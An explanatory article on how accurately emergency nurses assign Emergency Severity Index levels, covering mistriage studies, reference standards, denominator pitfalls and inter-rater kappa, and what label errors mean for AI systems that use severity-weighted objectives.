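# Lessons from emergency triage accuracy for AI systems that rank tasks by severity

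## How emergency triage works and what a severity-weighted objective is

Emergency triage is the sorting of patients by urgency when they arrive at a hospital's emergency department. A nurse assigns each patient a level on a scale, usually within a few minutes, and this level determines who sees a doctor first. Most emergency departments in the United States use the Emergency Severity Index (ESI), which runs from 1 (most urgent) to 5 (least urgent). An ESI level is an example of a severity label, a level or score that a person or model assigns to a case. AI systems now use severity labels to rank patients, posts flagged by users, and the systems' own possible mistakes, giving more weight to cases labeled severe. Emergency departments have used such labels for decades, and researchers have measured how often the labels are wrong, which patients the errors affect, and what consequences they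 have.

Emergency departments sort patients because some must wait when patients outnumber beds and staff. Sax, Warton and colleagues (2023) note in *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index* that researchers have linked long waits to higher mortality and more readmissions. At Nikaia General Hospital, which has the busiest emergency department in Greece, more than 1,000 patients can arrive in a 24-hour shift and some wait over six hours for a doctor, according to Tsiftsis, Tasioulis and Bampalis (2025) in *Adult Triage in the Emergency Department*. Only about one emergency patient in ten is critically ill, and treating patients in order of arrival could leave that patient waiting behind less urgent cases.

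### The four decision points of the ESI

The nurse works through four questions in a fixed order, A to D, and stops after one or two for the sickest patients. The Emergency Nurses Association's *Emergency Severity Index Handbook* (2023) contains the current version of the questions.

At decision point A, the nurse asks whether the patient needs an immediate lifesaving intervention, such as a breathing tube, defibrillation, a blood transfusion or epinephrine for a severe allergic reaction. If so, the patient is level 1 and treatment starts. Diagnostic tests do not count as interventions, so a stable patient with signs of a stroke is not level 1 just because they need an urgent brain scan.

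At decision point B, a patient is assigned level 2 if the situation is high-risk, if the patient is newly confused, lethargic or disoriented, or if the patient is in severe pain or distress. Chest pain that suggests a heart problem is level 2, as is a fever in someone on chemotherapy. The nurse must consider level 2 for pain rated 7 out of 10 or higher, but does not have to assign it. Someone with a broken bone and intact circulation can wait with ice and painkillers even at 10 out of 10, while the same rating from a kidney stone calls for level 2. The fifth edition dropped two questions from this step because nurses in crowded departments had been choosing levels based on the number of free beds instead of the patient's condition.

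The nurse reaches decision point C only with patients who seem stable, and then predicts how many types of resource the department will use before it can discharge, admit or transfer the patient. The patient is level 3 if the nurse predicts two or more types, level 4 if one, and level 5 if none. Laboratory tests count as one resource however many the doctor orders, so a blood count and a urine test are one resource, while a blood count and a chest X-ray are two. Oral medicines, crutches and prescription refills do not count as resources.

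At decision point D, the nurse checks the chosen level by taking a full set of vital signs and looking for high-risk values (called "danger zone" values in earlier editions). For an adult, these are a heart rate above 100, a breathing rate above 20 or an oxygen saturation below 92%; children have their own limits by age. If a value is past its limit, the nurse reconsiders the level but doesn't have to change it. In one of the handbook's cases, a 28-year-old woman has abdominal pain and had her last period eight weeks ago. She seems to be a level 3, but her pulse is 120 and her blood pressure is low, which could mean internal bleeding from a ruptured ectopic pregnancy, so the nurse moves her to level 2. A 34-year-old woman with abdominal pain, vomiting and a pulse of 102 stays at level 3 because her other vital signs are normal.

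### One scale, two quantities

Levels 1 and 2 thus depend on acuity, the danger the patient is in, while levels 3 to 5 depend mainly on the resources the patient is expected to need. Those resources are at best a rough guide to severity, and they vary with local custom. The same healthy 19-year-old with a sore throat is level 4 in a department that routinely takes throat cultures and level 5 in one that treats based on the examination.

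The mixture is useful in practice because many departments send patients at levels 4 and 5 to a separate "fast track", as *Does Practice Match Protocol?* describes, and a forecast of the work involved helps with that. It causes problems when someone reads the five levels as a single measure of severity. *Combining a Modified Emergency Severity Index Score with Chief Complaints* (Schunk, Balandin and colleagues, 2026) examined walk-in patients at two German university hospitals, where nurses had triaged them with a form of the ESI that leaves out vital signs. Overall, the share of patients who went home without admission rose as expected, from 33% at level 1 to 67% at level 3 and 90% at level 5. Among patients with palpitations, it fell from 81% at level 2 to 50% at level 5. The 81% rests on few people, since levels 1 and 2 held only 291 of the 26,845 patients, but the share for palpitations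 also barely changed between levels 3 and 4, which held many more patients.

The Emergency Nurses Association also cautions that the levels are ordinal data. They rank patients but do not measure the distances between them, so a level 1 and a level 5 do not average to a level 3. The scale does not indicate whether a level 2 patient matters twice or fifty times as much as a level 3 patient.

### Origin, versions and other scales

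Two emergency physicians, Richard Wuerz and David Eitel, devised the ESI in 1998, and two university hospitals began using it the following year. The Emergency Nurses Association acquired it in 2019 and published the fifth edition of the handbook in 2023. That edition is still current, and the association's *List of updates to ESI Handbook* (2025) contains only small corrections. Much of the research on accuracy, including the work of Sax and colleagues, concerns version 4, but it remains relevant because the association describes the algorithm as fundamentally unchanged.

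The Manchester Triage System, the Canadian Triage and Acuity Scale and the Australasian Triage Scale also sort patients by urgency into five levels. Unlike the ESI, they set a maximum wait for each level. A patient at the second level should see a doctor within 10 minutes under the Manchester system and within 15 under the Canadian one. Tsiftsis and colleagues find no clear advantage for any of the four systems.

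### How a level can be wrong

Undertriage means giving a case a less urgent level than it needed. If the nurse had left the woman with the possible ectopic pregnancy at level 3, she would have been undertriaged and might have bled in the waiting room. Overtriage means giving a case a more urgent level than it needed, as when a man with a simple broken ankle gets level 2 on his pain rating alone. Tsiftsis and colleagues point out that overtriaged patients fill the treatment area and keep sicker people outside it. Mistriage means either error, and Sax and colleagues estimate that it occurs in about a third of visits.

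These definitions depend on what the patient needed, which can be difficult to establish. The later fact or judgement against which researchers check a label is called the reference standard. Urgency has no generally accepted reference standard, as Wandl, Kellerer and colleagues (2025) observe in *Diagnostic test accuracy of the Emergency Severity Index*, so many studies use death soon after triage or admission to intensive care as a stand-in. Others use an expert panel or the treatment that the patient went on to receive. The choice affects which labels count as correct. Suppose a man with diabetes arrives unconscious from low blood sugar, gets an injection of glucose, wakes up and goes home. A nurse who labelled him level 1 was right, but a study that counts only deaths and intensive care admissions will record him as a false alarm.

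Two rates measure how well the labels match a reference standard. Sensitivity is the share of truly severe cases that get a severe label. The woman with the ectopic pregnancy raises it if she is labelled level 2 and lowers it if she is labelled level 3. Specificity is the share of non-severe cases that get a non-severe label, and the man with the broken ankle counts towards this rate. Both rates come from a confusion matrix, a table of how often each true class receives each label.

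The study by Schunk and colleagues supplies a real one. Germany plans to place an outpatient clinic beside the emergency department and to direct walk-in patients to one or the other at a shared desk. The researchers built an algorithm for that desk from the triage level and the patient's main complaint, ran it on past visits, and compared its choices with what had happened to each patient. Their reference standard was admission to hospital. For 11,512 patients whom they had kept aside for testing, the result was:

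| What happened to the patient | Algorithm chose emergency department | Algorithm chose outpatient clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Admitted to hospital | 2,071 | 909 |
| Went home | 3,200 | 5,332 |

Sensitivity is 2,071 out of 2,980, or 69.5%. Specificity is 5,332 out of 8,532, or 62.5%.

These rates count errors without regard to which patients they affect. Label noise means errors that do not favour or disfavour any group. For example, a tired nurse might enter a 3 instead of a 2 for a man with chest pain, but could as easily have made the same slip with the next patient. Label bias means errors that run in one direction for an identifiable group or kind of case. If an 80-year-old woman who takes beta blockers, drugs that slow the heart, is bleeding internally, her pulse may stay at 85 where a younger person's would climb to 120. The check at decision point D will then miss her, and it will tend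 to miss other patients on beta blockers too. Label bias can come from prejudice, but it can also occur without it, as in this case.

### Weighting by severity

A severity-weighted objective is a goal in which each case or error counts in proportion to its labelled severity. For n cases it can take the form

L = w(s₁)·ℓ₁ + w(s₂)·ℓ₂ + … + w(sₙ)·ℓₙ

where sᵢ is the severity label of case i, w(sᵢ) is the weight that goes with that label, and ℓᵢ is the loss on the case, meaning whatever one wants less of. The aim is to make L small. What counts as a loss depends on the use, and there are three uses to keep apart.

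When ordering a queue, the loss is the sum of each case's waiting time multiplied by its severity weight. Suppose two patients each need 20 minutes with the only doctor, and one has a weight of 10 and the other a weight of 1. Seeing the patient with the higher weight first gives a loss of 20, because only the other patient waits, while the reverse order gives 200. If all cases take equally long, seeing them from highest weight to lowest minimizes the loss. Raising the 10 to 100 would not change the order, so ordering such a queue requires only a ranking by severity, which an ordinal scale such as the ESI can provide.

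Some AI models use the information available on arrival to rank emergency patients by their risk of deterioration. *Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning* (Ashour and El-Banna, 2026) pooled four studies of such models in adults and found an area under the curve of 0.874. This figure measures only how well the models rank patients. Given one patient who became critically ill and one who did not, a model scores the first higher about 87% of the time.

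When errors are weighted, the loss is 1 if a model gets a case wrong and 0 if it gets it right, or some finer measure of the mistake. A developer testing a medical chatbot might count advice to stay at home with a heart attack as 20 errors and a needless referral for a cold as one. The sizes of the weights matter here as well as their order. Doubling the 20 can change which of two chatbots scores better, and there is no triage scale that shows whether 20 or 40 is correct. A wrong label distorts the score in evaluation, and in training it also changes the model, because training puts the most emphasis on reducing the errors with the most weight.

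The remaining use is deciding how confident a system must be before it acts. Let p be the probability that a case is severe. Holding back costs M if the case is severe (a miss), and acting costs F if it is not (a false alarm). The expected cost of holding back is p·M and that of acting is (1 − p)·F, so acting is the cheaper choice when

p > F / (F + M).

If a miss is as bad as nine false alarms, the system should act on any probability above 10%, but if the two are equally bad, the threshold rises to 50%. Severity can also raise this threshold when the action itself could do damage. For example, an AI coding agent may rename a file on moderate confidence but ask a person before it deletes a database.

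Such a weight can enter unnoticed, as it did in the German algorithm. The algorithm sent a patient at levels 3 to 5 to the outpatient clinic if at least 74% of similar patients had gone home, so a chance of admission above 26% kept the patient in the emergency department. Its designers chose this cut-off by maximising the Youden index, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus one and treats the two rates as equally important. By the formula above, a cut-off of 26% implies that a miss is almost three times as harmful as a false alarm, though no one had made that judgement. The ratio arose because the Youden index places the cut-off at the average admission rate, which was about 26% for patients at these levels.

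Schunk and colleagues recognised that the two errors should not be treated equally, because sending a patient who needs a hospital bed to the clinic is far more dangerous than the opposite error. They added a rule that sends everyone with acute headache or dizziness to the emergency department whatever the probability, which amounts to setting a very large M for those two complaints. In the data used to build the algorithm, the rule reduced the number of clinic patients who turned out to need intensive care, intermediate care or a stroke unit from 96 to 37.

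A good ranking does not determine where the cut-off should be. Ashour and El-Banna modelled scenarios in which AI triage led to 12 to 38 fewer missed critical illnesses per 10,000 visits, but 45 to 120 more false alarms. These figures are projections, and whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on M and F.

All three uses take the weight from the label, but the harm depends on the true severity, so a wrong label can give a case the wrong weight. The confusion matrix gives a rough idea of how large this problem is. Across the studies that Wandl and colleagues pooled, most of which treated levels 1 and 2 as urgent, the ESI had a sensitivity of 81.8% and a specificity of 70.5% for death soon after triage. If an urgent label carries a weight of 10 and any other label a weight of 1, patients who die receive an average weight of 0.818 × 10 + 0.182 × 1, or about 8.4, and patients who survive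 receive 0.295 × 10 + 0.705 × 1, or about 3.7. The ratio between them is about 2.3 to one instead of the intended ten to one. This shrinkage is only partly due to wrong labels, because many survivors with urgent labels were in real danger and treatment saved them.

Biased labels also make the objective weight groups of patients differently. If sensitivity were only 60% for older patients, those who die would have an average weight of 6.4, about three quarters of the 8.4 for patients in general, even though the objective has no term for age.

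## Five million emergency visits checked against the care that followed

Most early studies of how often triage levels are wrong relied on experts to reread charts or judge written cases, which kept the samples small. Sax and colleagues instead wrote rules that a computer could apply to electronic health records. They ran them on 5,315,176 adult visits between 2016 and 2020 to the 21 emergency departments of Kaiser Permanente Northern California, a health system that cares for more than 4.5 million people.

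### How the researchers defined a wrong level

Five emergency physicians and three emergency nurses drew up the rules through a modified Delphi process, in which experts revise their answers over several rounds until they largely agree. They sorted emergency treatments into four grades. Grade 1 means a lifesaving intervention within an hour of arrival, such as ventilation through a tube, a transfusion or a transfer to intensive care, and it also covers death in the department. Grade 2 includes the same interventions after the first hour, a further list of urgent drugs, and breathing support through a mask. Grades 3 and 4 are less critical. The most critical event of the visit determined the patient's grade. The researchers also counted the types of resource that the department used, much as the ESI does, and combined the two measures:

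| Level the nurse assigned | Undertriage if the patient had | Overtriage if the patient had |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (not possible) | fewer than two types of resource and no grade 1 or 2 intervention |
| 2 | a grade 1 intervention | fewer than two types of resource |
| 3 | a grade 1 or 2 intervention | fewer than two types of resource |
| 4 | two or more types of resource, an intervention of any grade, or a hospital admission | no resources |
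| 5 | any resource, an intervention of any grade, or a hospital admission | (not possible) |

When clinicians checked a sample of records by hand, they nearly always agreed with the computer.

Under these rules, overtriage at levels 2 and 3 depends only on the resource count. If a man with chest pain gets level 2, has a blood test and a chest X-ray, and goes home with indigestion, his level counts as correct. A woman with a sprained ankle who gets level 3 and needs only an X-ray counts as overtriaged, although the nurse never thought she was in danger. The overtriage rate therefore reflects overestimates of the tests and treatment patients will need more than overestimates of the danger they are in.

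### Results in adults

By these rules, nurses mistriaged 1,713,260 visits (32.2%). They undertriaged 176,131 (3.3%) and overtriaged 1,537,129 (28.9%). The health system's announcement, Kaiser Permanente's *Widely used triage method overestimates severity*, gives an overtriage rate of about 25%, but the published paper reports 28.9%. Earlier studies of the ESI found rates from 12% to 45%, depending on how they defined mistriage.

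Sax and colleagues also counted the more serious errors separately. They called undertriage meaningful if a patient at level 3 or 4 had a grade 1 or 2 intervention, or if a patient at level 5 had an intervention of any grade or used at least two types of resource. There were 57,794 such visits, about 1.1% of the total. Overtriage was meaningful if a patient at level 2 or 3 went home without using any resources, as happened in 373,958 visits, or 7.0%. By this stricter count, about 8% of visits were assigned the wrong level.

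The 32.2% has nevertheless become a standard figure for the unreliability of triage labels. For example, *Multi-Evidence Clinical Reasoning With Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Emergency Triage*, a study of an AI triage system, cites it as evidence that nurses' levels are imperfect proxies for true acuity. That conclusion is sound, but the figure does not mean that nurses misjudge danger in a third of patients.

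Sensitivity and specificity are more informative about danger. Nurses assigned level 1 or 2 to 65.9% of the patients who had a grade 1 or 2 intervention (sensitivity), and level 3, 4 or 5 to 83.4% of the rest (specificity). The patients they missed included people with strokes who needed clot-dissolving drugs, whom they assigned level 4, and people with septic shock who needed a breathing tube, whom they assigned level 3.

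For the sickest patients, the result depends on what counts as a miss. Of those who had a grade 1 intervention, 39.1% were assigned level 1, 46.8% level 2 and 14.1% a lower level. The paper describes the 60.9% who were not assigned level 1 as undertriaged. But about three quarters of those were assigned level 2, which still put them ahead of most of the waiting room. If level 2 counts as urgent, sensitivity for these patients is 85.9%.

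Most of the misses behind the 65.9% therefore involve grade 2 interventions. About a fifth of all meaningful undertriage consists of 11,984 visits in which a patient at level 3 received 50% dextrose, a concentrated sugar solution for dangerously low blood sugar. More than half of these patients were taking insulin or a sulfonylurea, both of which lower blood sugar. Some may have been stable at triage and then gone hours without food in the waiting room, in which case the nurse's original level was reasonable. The researchers used the time of each intervention to allow for such changes, but acknowledge that their measures cannot fully account for unexpected deterioration.

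Nurses also had trouble recognising patients who needed little care. They assigned level 4 or 5 to only half of the patients who used fewer than two types of resource and had no critical intervention. They assigned level 3 to 61.4% of all visits. Dana Sax, the lead author, said in Kaiser Permanente's announcement that the concentration of patients in the middle levels suggests a five-level system "may not really be that useful".

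Part of the difficulty is that emergency physicians can differ twofold in how many resources they use, as Sax and colleagues note. They also suggest that the triage level may influence what the doctor orders. If a doctor sees a level 3 and orders a blood test and a scan that a level 4 would not have prompted, the level 3 is counted as correct only because the nurse assigned it. The true rate of overtriage would then be higher than 28.9%.

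### Results in children

*Emergency Severity Index Version 4 and Triage of Pediatric Emergency Department Patients* (2024) applied a similar method to 1,016,816 visits by children to the same 21 departments over the same five years. Nurses chose the correct level in 34.1% of visits, overtriaged 58.5% and undertriaged 7.4%. Children are harder to assess because normal vital signs change with age and small children cannot describe their symptoms, but some of the overtriage may come from the study's definitions.

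The health records did not reliably show specialist consultations or simple procedures such as stitches, so the researchers left both out of the resource count. Under the ESI, which counts both, a nurse who expects a child with a cut to need only stitches should choose level 4. If the child gets the stitches and goes home, the record shows no resources and the study classifies the visit as overtriage. The adult study has the same gap.

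This omission is among the objections in SGEM's *Are ESI Levels Accurate for Triage of Pediatric Patients* (2025), a review by the podcast The Skeptics' Guide to Emergency Medicine. The reviewers accept that the ESI is often inaccurate for children but are unsure about the reported rate. They also ask whether it matters if a child at level 4 should have been at level 5, and would instead direct improvement efforts at cases where a child at level 4 or 5 needed immediate treatment.

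Measured rates of mistriage can depend heavily on how the correct level is defined. *Overtriage and Undertriage of Children Presenting to the Emergency Department* (Hoffmann, Foster and colleagues, 2026) examined visits to 15 US children's emergency departments by children with mental health and behavioural symptoms, and classified 57% as overtriage and 8% as undertriage. Nurses had given level 2 to 83.5% of the children. The ESI handbook recommends this level for a child who is a danger to themselves or others, but the researchers judged it by vital signs, pain, consciousness and emergency drugs. A suicidal girl who is physically stable and needs no such drugs therefore counts as overtriaged even though the nurse followed the handbook. She would belong at level 2 under the standard in the Kaiser study of children, which treated suicidality as a grade 2 event if it was the main reason for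 the visit, according to MDedge's *How Common Is Pediatric Emergency Mistriage*.

### The denominator problem

Nurses can miss a third of critically ill patients even when the undertriage rate in adults is 3.3%, because that rate is a share of all visits, not just visits by critically ill patients.

The published rates imply that roughly 3% of the Kaiser visits involved a grade 1 or 2 intervention. Nurses missed a third of these, or about 1% of all visits. The rest of the 3.3% consists mostly of patients assigned level 2 who needed level 1, and patients assigned levels 4 and 5 who needed more care than the nurse expected.

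The undertriage rate can therefore be low even when nurses completely fail to recognise danger. If the nurses had given every patient level 3, only the patients with grade 1 or 2 interventions would have counted as undertriaged, or about 3.1% of visits. This is slightly better than the actual 3.3%, even though the nurses would not have identified any critically ill patients.

The choice of denominator can reverse a comparison between groups. Nguyen (2026), in *Age Differences in the Discrimination and Level‐Specific Risk of Emergency Severity Index*, analysed 418,025 stays at a Boston emergency department and counted patients as critical if they died in hospital or entered intensive care within 24 hours. Nurses gave level 3, 4 or 5 to 11.1% of critical patients aged 80 and over and to 14.0% of those aged 18 to 64, so they missed a smaller share of critical patients in the older group. But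 per 100 stays, critical or not, they missed 1.42 patients in the older group and 0.55 in the younger, because critical illness is much more common in old age.

### What an urgent label means in 100,000 visits

Wandl and colleagues report sensitivity and specificity, which avoids the ambiguity of a single mistriage rate. Their meta-analysis covers 27 studies and 510,777 adult patients. For admission to intensive care, pooled sensitivity is 81.5% and specificity is 81.7%. For death soon after triage, sensitivity is 81.8% and specificity is 70.5%. Judged by either outcome, triage misses nearly a fifth of critical patients.

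Suppose 100,000 people visit an emergency department and 1% of them die soon afterwards. This is close to the share of stays in Nguyen's Boston data that ended in death, though some of those patients died later in their hospital stay. At the pooled rates for death, the confusion matrix is:

| What happened to the patient | Urgent label | Other label | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Died | 818 | 182 | 1,000 |
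| Survived | 29,205 | 69,795 | 99,000 |

Of the 30,023 urgent labels, 818 (2.7%) belong to patients who die. The percentage is low mainly because death is rare. If only 0.1% of patients died, it would be below 0.3% with the same sensitivity and specificity.

The labels still help predict death. In the example, patients with an urgent label have a 2.7% risk of death, about ten times the 0.26% risk for all other patients. Many of the 29,205 "false alarms" were also justified, because prompt treatment kept those patients alive.

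Across the pooled studies, sensitivity for death ranged from 46% to 100% and specificity from 19% to 90%. At a specificity of 19%, the 100,000 visits would produce about 80,000 false alarms, and an urgent label would hardly distinguish one patient from another. Most of the studies with very low results enrolled only particular groups, such as older patients or people with cancer or sepsis. When Wandl and colleagues excluded such studies, sensitivity for death rose slightly to 83.4% and specificity to 75.8%. Most of the 27 were single-center studies at academic hospitals, and half had fewer than about 1,800 participants, so rates at a community hospital could be quite different.

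### How the reference standard changes the error rate

The Kaiser study and the meta-analysis define a critical patient differently, so their sensitivities of 65.9% and 82% are not directly comparable. A patient who is assigned level 3, receives dextrose and goes home is a miss under the Kaiser rules, but not in a study that counts only deaths or intensive care admissions. For grade 1 interventions, which are closer to the meta-analysis's outcomes, the Kaiser nurses' sensitivity was 85.9%, similar to the pooled figures.

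The same effect appears within a single hospital. *The association between urgency level and hospital admission, mortality and resource utilization* (van Wegen, Fransen and colleagues, 2025) compared three triage scales using 696,518 visits to Dutch emergency departments. One hospital used the ESI for 214,267 visits. Its nurses had given level 1 or 2 to 89% of the patients who died in the emergency department, 83% of those who went to intensive care and 62% of those who died later in their hospital stay. For the same set of labels, the share of missed patients ranges from 11% to 38%, depending on the outcome chosen. Some of the later deaths probably had little to do with urgency. For example, a man with advanced cancer may be in no immediate danger when he arrives but die on the ward two weeks later.

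Studies that judge triage by patient outcomes can also miss mistakes that someone later corrected. *Development of outcomes for evaluating emergency care triage* gives the example of anaphylactic shock, a life-threatening allergic reaction. If a nurse misses it but a doctor treats it in time to prevent death and intensive care, a study based on those outcomes records no error. The Kaiser rules can catch more of these cases because they count urgent treatments as well as deaths. In an earlier review, only 12 of 66 triage validation studies used death as an outcome.

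Researchers usually exclude visits with no recorded triage level, as Sax and colleagues did, which leaves some critical patients out of the sensitivity calculation. In Nguyen's data, only about 2% of visits had no recorded level, but 42% of these visits among patients aged 18 to 64 and 63% among patients aged 80 and over had a critical outcome. If staff rushed many of these patients straight to treatment without entering a level, they recognised the danger correctly and the published sensitivity is too low.

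### Death rates and shares of deaths in the Dutch comparison

Van Wegen and colleagues concluded that the ESI separates urgent from non-urgent patients better than the Manchester Triage System or the Netherlands Triage Standard, which Dutch general practices and ambulance services also use. They report that mortality at the lowest urgency level was 0.8% under the ESI, 6.3% under the Manchester system and 12.4% under the Dutch standard. If these were death rates, one in eight patients whom nurses considered non-urgent under the Dutch standard would have died.

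The counts in the paper show that they are shares of deaths. Of all patients who died in hospital after triage under the Dutch standard, 12.4% had the lowest level. Dividing the deaths by the number of patients at that level gives the death rate:

| Scale | Hospital deaths, all levels | Deaths at the lowest level | Share of deaths | Patients at the lowest level | Death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
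| ESI | 4,029 | 32 | 0.8% | 27,718 | 0.12% |
| Manchester Triage System | 5,529 | 349 | 6.3% | 93,456 | 0.37% |
| Netherlands Triage Standard | 3,287 | 407 | 12.4% | 63,039 | 0.65% |

The ESI still comes out best, but the Dutch standard's figure is now less than six times the ESI's, down from nearly 16 times. Much of the original gap arose because a level with more patients tends to contain more of the deaths, and nurses put 39% of patients at the lowest level under the Dutch standard but only 13% under the ESI. The researchers had merged the two lowest levels of each scale (levels 4 and 5 for the ESI).

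The hospital admission rates for the lowest level have a related problem. The paper gives 3.9% for the ESI, 23.1% for the Manchester system and 34.3% for the Dutch standard, but each figure adds three percentages with different denominators: the lowest level's share of admissions to regular wards, to intermediate or cardiac care, and to intensive care. Dividing the lowest level's admissions by its number of patients gives about 7%, 19% and 26%.

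The comparison is weaker evidence for the ESI than its size suggests. Only one hospital used the ESI, so the data cannot separate the scale's effect from the hospital's. The patients may also have differed. Hospital specialists had referred more than half of those at the lowest level under the Dutch standard, possibly because these patients were already likely to need admission.

In *Comment on van wegen et al*, a letter to the journal, Mirhaghi (2025) repeats the shares of deaths as mortality and then makes another denominator error. For deaths in the emergency department under the ESI, Mirhaghi adds 11% undertriage to 19% overtriage and describes the resulting 30% mistriage rate as consistent with earlier findings such as Kaiser's 32.2%. But the 11% is a share of the 291 patients who died, and the 19% is a share of the patients who did not. The undertriaged group is only 33 people, or about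 0.015% of visits, so the resemblance to the Kaiser figure is a coincidence.

### The defence that triage only orders a queue

Wandl and colleagues argue that the ESI performs reasonably well for its purpose, which is only to set the order in which doctors examine everyone. A triage nurse has little information and very little time, and is not supposed to diagnose every dangerous condition or decide who can go home.

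In a small example, triage halves the number of people ahead of a dying patient, even with so many false alarms. Suppose the patient is in a waiting room with 40 other people, 12 of whom have urgent labels, the same proportion as in the 100,000 visits. Doctors see urgent patients first and otherwise follow the order of arrival. If the nurse labeled the dying patient urgent, an average of six people are ahead. If she did not, an average of 26 are ahead: the 12 urgent patients and half of the other 28. With a sensitivity of 81.8%, the overall average is just under 10, compared with 20 if doctors ignored the labels.

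However, the patients whom the nurse missed have 26 people ahead of them and are worse off than they would be without triage. How much this matters depends on how long they wait. When the department is quiet, a doctor may correct the error within minutes, but during a wait of several hours the assigned level can determine whether treatment comes in time. Sax and colleagues did not examine what happened to patients given the wrong level, though *Emergency Department Triage Accuracy and Delays in Care for High-Risk Conditions* later used their definitions to measure delays in three emergency conditions.

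The defence also does not justify using the level as a final judgement about who is at risk. Wandl and colleagues write that a hospital relying on the ESI alone for that would overlook one in five high-risk patients, "clearly an unacceptable rate". They advise doctors and nurses to stay cautious with patients triaged as low risk. They also point out that a simple test such as an electrocardiogram can quickly show that someone with an urgent label can wait. A department that sent patients at levels 4 and 5 home from the triage desk would lose the chance to correct the nurse's mistakes.

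## Whether two raters give the same patient the same level

Error rates based on what later happened to patients depend on the choice of reference standard. Researchers can avoid that choice by having two people triage the same patient independently and counting how often their levels match. This measures how reliable the labels are. It also gives a minimum error rate, because when two nurses give a patient different levels, at least one of them is wrong. If they differ on 40% of patients, their error rates average at least 20%. The actual average can be higher, because two nurses who share a misconception will agree on the wrong level.

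### Kappa and weighted kappa

The simplest measure is the share of patients on whom the raters agree exactly. Some of this agreement is due to chance. Two nurses who gave level 3 to nearly everyone would usually agree even if they never looked at the patients. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by removing the agreement expected by chance, as MedCalc's *Inter-Rater Agreement (Kappa)* explains:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

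Here Pₒ is the share of patients to whom both raters gave the same level. Pₑ is the share expected if each rater used every level as often as they actually did but assigned the levels at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance.

Suppose two nurses triage the same 100 patients:

| First nurse | Second nurse: 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
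| 1 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| 2 | 0 | 13 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| 3 | 0 | 7 | 38 | 0 | 0 | 45 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 22 | 0 | 22 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Total | 5 | 20 | 45 | 22 | 8 | 100 |

The two raters agree on 86 of 100 patients, so the observed agreement, Pₒ, is 0.86. Each rater gives level 3 to 45% of patients, so by chance they would both choose it for 0.45 × 0.45, or about 20%, of patients. Adding the other four levels brings the agreement expected by chance, Pₑ, to 0.30. Kappa is therefore (0.86 − 0.30) / (1 − 0.30), or 0.80.

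Kappa treats all disagreements alike, even though a patient who gets level 1 from one nurse and level 5 from the other is more worrying than one who gets 4 and 5. Weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses. In the quadratic version, each disagreement counts by the square of its distance, so a gap of one level counts 1, a gap of two counts 4, and the gap between levels 1 and 5 counts 16:

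weighted κ = 1 − (observed average squared gap) / (average squared gap expected by chance)

In the example, 14 patients have a gap of one level, so the observed average gap is 0.14. The average gap expected by chance is 1.87, so weighted kappa is 0.93. Researchers often describe values above 0.8 as almost perfect agreement.

But of the 20 patients whom the first nurse put at level 2, the second put seven (35%) at level 3. The boundary between these levels matters most for waiting. *Accuracy of emergency department triage using the Emergency Severity Index* (Hinson, Martinez and colleagues, 2018) describes a Brazilian hospital where patients at levels 1 and 2 go straight to a room, while those at level 3 often wait hours. Patients at levels 4 and 5 go to the same fast track there, so a disagreement between those two levels changes little.

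Neither coefficient depends on which boundary the nurses disagree about. Suppose all 14 disagreements were between levels 3 and 4 instead, and each nurse still used every level as often as before. Kappa would still be 0.80 and weighted kappa 0.93, although the nurses would now agree on every patient at level 2. In the original table, kappa falls to 0.49 when calculated only for the 65 patients at levels 2 and 3, where the nurses disagreed about who could wait. It is higher for the full table because that includes patients at other levels, whose ratings were easy to agree on.

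The disagreement matters more when a severity-weighted objective uses the labels. If levels 1 and 2 have a weight of 10 and the other levels have a weight of 1, then 14 of the 100 patients would count ten times as much under one nurse's label as under the other's.

Real data show the same pattern. In *Evaluating implementation of the emergency severity index in a Belgian hospital* (2014), Bergs, Verelst and colleagues trained nurses in the ESI and compared their levels for written cases with the answers in the ESI manual. The nurses chose the correct level for 77.5% of cases. They did worst on level 2 cases, getting 37.8% wrong, and 99.2% of those errors were undertriage. Unweighted kappa was 0.72. It rose to 0.84 with linear weights (a gap of two levels counts twice as much as a gap of one) and to 0.92 with quadratic weights. A weighting scheme designed for triage gave 0.79, closer to the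 unweighted figure than either of these. Van der Wulp and van Stel, in *Adjusting weighted kappa for severity of mistriage decreases reported reliability*, also found that agreement looks worse when the weights reflect how serious a mistriage is.

*Comment on Alquraini et al* (Mirhaghi, 2015) adds that quadratic weights put most emphasis on extreme disagreements, which are rare because few patients are at the ends of the scale. Most disagreements are by one level, and these hardly lower the coefficient. Agreement can be much lower in the middle of the scale. *Validation of the Hong Kong Accident and Emergency Triage Guidelines* (Fan and Leung, 2013) compared assigned levels with the correct ones and found a weighted kappa of 0.77 for all patients but 0.56 for patients at levels 3 and 4 alone.

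### Agreement on written cases

Many reliability studies use written cases so that dozens of nurses can triage the same patient. In *Assessment of inter-observer reliability of two five-level triage and acuity scales*, Worster, Gilboy and colleagues randomly assigned ten experienced nurses to three hours of training in either the ESI or the Canadian scale, which the nurses already used. Each nurse then triaged 200 cases based on real visits. The researchers concluded that the two scales were equally reliable, with agreement of about 0.9.

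Yarnold (2014), in *How to Assess Inter-Observer Reliability of Ratings Made on Ordinal Scales*, reanalysed the data and reported how often pairs of nurses chose exactly the same level. The four ESI pairs that matched best chose the same level in only 58% to 62% of cases. Two nurses can therefore have an agreement of 0.9 on a weighted scale and still give different levels to about four patients in ten.

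The disagreements centred on the most urgent cases. For two of the ten pairs of nurses using the ESI, the best statistical match paired one nurse's level 1 with the other's level 2, and vice versa. Yarnold attributes this to inexperience, because none of these nurses had used the ESI before the study. The pattern at the top of the scale is uncertain, because few cases were at level 1 and the analysis relies on software from Yarnold's own company. The percentages of exact agreement do not depend on the software.

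A larger test used 25 standard cases with published answers. *ESI*, from JournalFeed, a digest for physicians, reports that 87 nurses in the United States, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates chose the correct level 59% of the time. They undertriaged 27.6% of cases and overtriaged 13.2%. Accuracy was 76% for medium-acuity cases but 44% for high-acuity ones, where a mistake is most dangerous. Agreement among the nurses was 0.73 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa that can handle many raters. The sites did not differ in accuracy, and experienced nurses did no better than others.

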